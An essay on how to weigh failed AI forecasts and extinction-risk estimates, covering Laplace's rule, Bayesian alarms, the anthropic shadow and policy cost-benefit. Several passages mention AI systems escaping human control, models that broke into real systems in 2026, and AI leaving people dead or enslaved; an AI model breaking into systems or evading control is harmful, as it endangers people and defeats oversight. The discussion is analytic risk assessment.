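If waiting for human-level AI is like searching a desk for a letter that may not be there, with each decade a drawer, then missed dates should make people somewhat more doubtful that it will ever come, but no more doubtful that it will come in the next decade. This depends on their starting assumptions. Someone who strongly suspected at the start that such AI is impossible should be much more suspicious by now, although recent progress is evidence against that view.

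A missed arrival date has even less bearing on whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, said publicly that if companies build superintelligence without better methods of control, he expects people to "permanently lose control of it", according to Axios. Nobody has built superintelligence, so no failed prediction has tested that claim.

### Thirty failures in a row

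Laplace's rule of succession, which Grilo used to check Metaculus, turns the argument from past failures into a number. After *n* failures in a row, it gives another failure a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 30 failed predictions this is

(30 + 1) ÷ (30 + 2) = 31/32 ≈ 96.9 per cent,

which leaves the next prediction a 3.1 per cent chance of being right.

The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, as with repeated tosses of a bent coin. The arrival of a technology is different, because it happens only once and people are working on it all the time. Computer chess is a good example. Simon and Newell's ten years ran out in late 1967, or in 1968 counting from publication. Suppose that someone had predicted every January from 1967 onwards that a computer would beat the world champion that year:

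| Start of | Failures so far | Chance for that year under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 0 | 50% |
| 1977 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 1987 | 20 | 4.5% |
| 1997 | 30 | 3.1% |

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. A rule that lowered the odds of a computer victory after each failed prediction would have lowered them as chess machines improved, reaching its lowest estimate in the year Deep Blue won. A 1995 textbook's forecast was far better because it extrapolated from the machines' chess ratings instead of from earlier predictions.

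A sceptic who said "not this year" with complete certainty every January from 1967 to 1997 would have been right 30 times out of 31 and earned an excellent Brier score of about 0.03. But like Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts, those predictions would not have warned anyone that the win was coming.

The rule is also less dismissive than it looks. After 30 yearly failures, the chance of ten more in a row is

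31/32 × 32/33 × … × 40/41 = 31/41 ≈ 76 per cent,

so the rule gives a 24 per cent chance that the event happens within ten years. And the answer depends on how one counts. If all 30 predictions had named the same year, there would have been only one test, and the rule would give the next year a one-in-three chance.

Laplace's rule of succession can also make success look far too likely. After 300 failed designs for a perpetual-motion machine, it still gives the next design a 1 in 302 chance, although physics rules such machines out. The rule is for people who know only the number of past successes and failures. Laplace, who applied it to whether the sun would rise, noted that a person who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident.

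### Alarms that depend on evidence

Past failures are more useful for judging the person who raises the alarm. Take two more invented forecasters. Clara says that human-level AI is close 95 per cent of the time, whether it is or not. Dev says so 80 per cent of the time when it is close and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. A listener starts by giving "close" a 10 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears one of them raise the alarm. Bayes' rule gives:

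| Who raises the alarm | Chance of alarm if close ÷ if not | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Dev | 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Clara's alarm doesn't change the listener's estimate, even if she happens to be right. An alarm from a stranger who is equally likely to be like Clara or like Dev moves the estimate to about 14 per cent.

Suppose the stranger has raised the alarm on three earlier occasions when AI wasn't close. The probability of doing that is 0.86 (0.95³) for a Clara and 0.008 (0.2³) for a Dev. The stranger is almost certainly a Clara, so the listener's estimate goes back to 10 per cent.

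Still, the listener has no reason to go below 10 per cent, because false alarms can make a forecaster's warnings uninformative but don't make them evidence of safety. One of Alexander's readers suggested that since big events usually come unpredicted, a prediction of AI doom should make doom seem less likely. That would follow only if forecasters were more likely to raise the alarm when there was no danger than when there was, which seems unlikely of people who study AI for a living.

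Real forecasters are harder to sort. Ray Kurzweil has kept the same date, 2029, since 1999, so his repeating it in 2026 adds no new information, though he may turn out to be right. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then earlier, and Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, is even more like Dev. For a year and a half he argued that models were held back by their inability to learn as people do. He changed his mind in November, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Moving a date doesn't prove good judgement, however, because people can also change their forecasts to match the mood of their friends.

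Several people who change their minds together may also be relying on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's study of Anthropic the biggest single source for their new forecast, and Patel's first piece of evidence is the same study. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, was responding to Lifland and colleagues when he put the chance at maybe 20 per cent that within a year AI would have left ordinary people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. If each independent alarm from someone like Dev multiplies the odds by 4, three of them should move a listener from 10 per cent to 88 per cent, but three people repeating one report should move the listener only to 31 per cent.

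### Forecasts that nobody could see come true

As with Russell's odds on nuclear war, nobody would be left to record that a forecast of human extinction had come true. Every such forecast that people have been able to check was wrong, and would have been wrong however dangerous the world was. So these failures seem to be no evidence of how dangerous the world is.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave this problem its name, in which "anthropic" refers to the conditions that observers need in order to exist. The paper argues that people who estimate risks from past frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that would have left no one to make the estimate.

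An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), has a simple model. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* the chance that the line leading to humans survives it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in them is

*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Survivors would see a catastrophe in one in eleven histories when the true rate was one in two, so they would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

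Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors' records make the world look safer than it is, but denies that this makes them a bad guide to risk. Survival is itself evidence of safety, because people are unlikely to last long in a very dangerous world. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where each era has a 50 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and 1,000 safer ones, where the chance is 10 per cent. On both, life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. After ten eras, about one dangerous planet and 39 safer ones will have inhabitants and a record of exactly one eruption. The people on the dangerous planet will be badly misled about their risk, as Ćirković and colleagues say. But the odds are about 39 to 1 that anyone with that record lives on a safer planet.

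A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that there is only one Earth, and that its inhabitants could not have observed their own extinction. Thomas answers that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. This seems right. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives because every marksman misses. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

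This gives neither side much evidence about AI. Even if Thomas is right, survival is evidence only about dangers people have lived through, and nobody has lived with superintelligence. Smaller accidents are more informative because people survive to study them. The models that broke into real systems in 2026, for example, left records for researchers to examine.

### Whether extinction probabilities are reliable

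In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against using numbers like Hubinger's in government. They say forecasters can justify a probability with past cases, theory or judgement. Insurers use past cases. Astronomers can also use theory. They estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from thousands of small impacts, and use physics to work out how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin agriculture. Without past cases or theory, forecasters can only offer judgement, and the essay calls the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

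Past cases don't help estimate the risk of extinction from AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk, but only for today's technology, and people are worried about later technology.

The judgements also vary widely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster still put it at 0.38 per cent after months of debate. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more if they had to rely on either group, because trained forecasters have often beaten specialists. On the tournament's questions about AI progress, however, the experts have since proved more accurate than the superforecasters.

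Their most original argument is that a good track record can't show that a forecaster's estimates of remote dangers are reliable. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second exaggerates every danger less likely than that, yet it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, to show reliably which forecaster was better.

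That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects them differently. If both answered the same questions, a similar calculation gives roughly 80,000. That is still far more than anyone will answer, so the argument holds for telling a 1 per cent risk from one in a million. It is weaker for bigger exaggerations, because someone who never gave a probability below 10 per cent would be detectable after about 800 shared questions. Even then, the test could miss a person who exaggerates only about AI.

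Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. One reason is the same self-selection that may make researchers' arrival dates too early. Another is that a high number can signal commitment among AI safety researchers. They leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low because, they argue, anyone who wants governments to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the true number is low.

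Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing burdensome policies on probabilities that nobody can justify to the people who will bear the burden. They don't object in principle to giving even unusual events a probability, as Bayesian reasoning allows. Some replies overlook this distinction. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), for example, accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning.

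A product manager at Metaculus gave a better answer in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that everyone makes claims about the future and that vague words hide disagreements. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators wrote that it probably wouldn't or certainly wouldn't, while the Metaculus estimate rose from 34 per cent in mid-December to 45 and then 70. The example supports forecasting, but it is much less useful as a defence of extinction forecasts, because wars have many precedents and the question was settled within weeks.

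In an example from the same reply, two people put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and at 10 per cent, then see an AI-assisted cyberattack black out the United States for a day. The first person, who had given the attack a 1 per cent chance, now raises the extinction risk to one in a thousand. This breaks the rules of probability, because seeing an event with a 1 per cent chance can multiply another probability by at most 100, so the new estimate can be no higher than one in ten thousand. The error supports the essay, since nobody could have caught it if the two people had said "negligible" and "serious" instead of giving numbers.

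However, people can still misunderstand a forecast that has a number attached. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times smaller. Axios, writing about Hubinger, similarly says that 10 per cent can be shorthand for great uncertainty inside a laboratory, but nobody would board an aircraft with those odds. The blogger wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, adds that most people would be frantic if they believed such a number, so the researchers' calm makes them hard to believe. That calm may be evidence of how sincere they are, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

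Aryeh Englander raised the most awkward objection in the discussion on the blog, then called AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. Another reader noted that forecasts seldom specify how people will respond. A 10 per cent estimate is far more alarming if it assumes governments will step in than if it assumes they won't.

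### Where the disagreement lies in late 2026

The best-informed people on either side of the 2027 claim hardly mention past failures. They disagree about what AI research consists of.

Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is models' progress in mathematics, from making mistakes in four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He accepts that they did this without inventing new theories or asking profound questions. But he argues that AI companies only need changes that measurably improve their models, and a machine can try thousands. He also cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under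 1 per cent in February.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect rapid progress and call AI transformative. They doubt that tasks with checkable answers are a good guide to other tasks, and see "a growing chasm" between the two. When they had AI agents write research papers about AI, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They also think people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI might find new drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years. They treat this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs, not as proof that nothing will change.

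The rejected papers are weaker evidence against Patel than they seem, because a company can improve its models without writing a good paper. But mathematics is also an imperfect guide, since a failed training run can cost far more than a failed proof. One critic told Patel that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because a model's score can often rise without the model getting more capable. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests measures that would be harder to cheat, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. That is a good idea for a test, but so far it is only a proposal.

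Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. He discusses this with Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagree mainly about whether better AI researchers could keep improving AI many times over with roughly the same computers and data. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too thin and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Though sceptical on this point, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any game on a large online store and fold laundry at about human speed.

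They agreed that the gap between them was not huge, and that either number makes a serious plan necessary. Someone who cites Erdil's 2040 estimate as reassurance is leaving out his 20 per cent figure.

### The cost of being wrong

The earlier rule about crying wolf compared the cost of a false alarm with the cost of an attack. For an actual policy one also has to ask how much good it would do. A measure is worth taking if

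chance of catastrophe × share of that chance it removes × harm > cost of the measure.

Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the measure costs, the measure is worth taking when the chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. By the median AI expert's 3 per cent or Hubinger's 10, people should adopt it, but by the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent they shouldn't. If the measure were ten times cheaper, the threshold would drop to 0.1 per cent, and all three estimates would support it. (Hubinger's covers ten years and the others run to 2100, so his is even further from theirs than it looks.)

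Unreliable risk estimates matter little when deciding on modest precautions, such as outside inspections or better defences against cyberattacks, but a great deal when deciding on a long halt to AI development, which might delay medicines and would be hard to enforce. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander replied that policies should also work if the risk is high, and modest precautions might not be enough in that case.

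Putting an infinite value on all future lives makes the calculation useless, because any chance of extinction above zero would then justify any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. But the danger looks serious even when counting only the 8.3 billion people alive today, since a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction corresponds to about 32 million expected deaths.

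Missing a real danger of this kind would be worse than any single false alarm, because nobody could learn from the mistake. That is a good reason to act even when the probability is fairly low, but false alarms can also do lasting harm, as India's sterilisation campaign did in response to a predicted famine that never happened. An unnecessary pause in AI could at least be ended, unless governments refused to give up their new powers.

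The rule also assumes that the measure makes people safer. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI would raise the risk, a higher chance of catastrophe makes restriction a *worse* idea. Lifland and colleagues call a pause or a substantial slowdown "incredibly urgent", partly because they think companies won't be able to control a superhuman AI researcher. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, even at 20 per cent.
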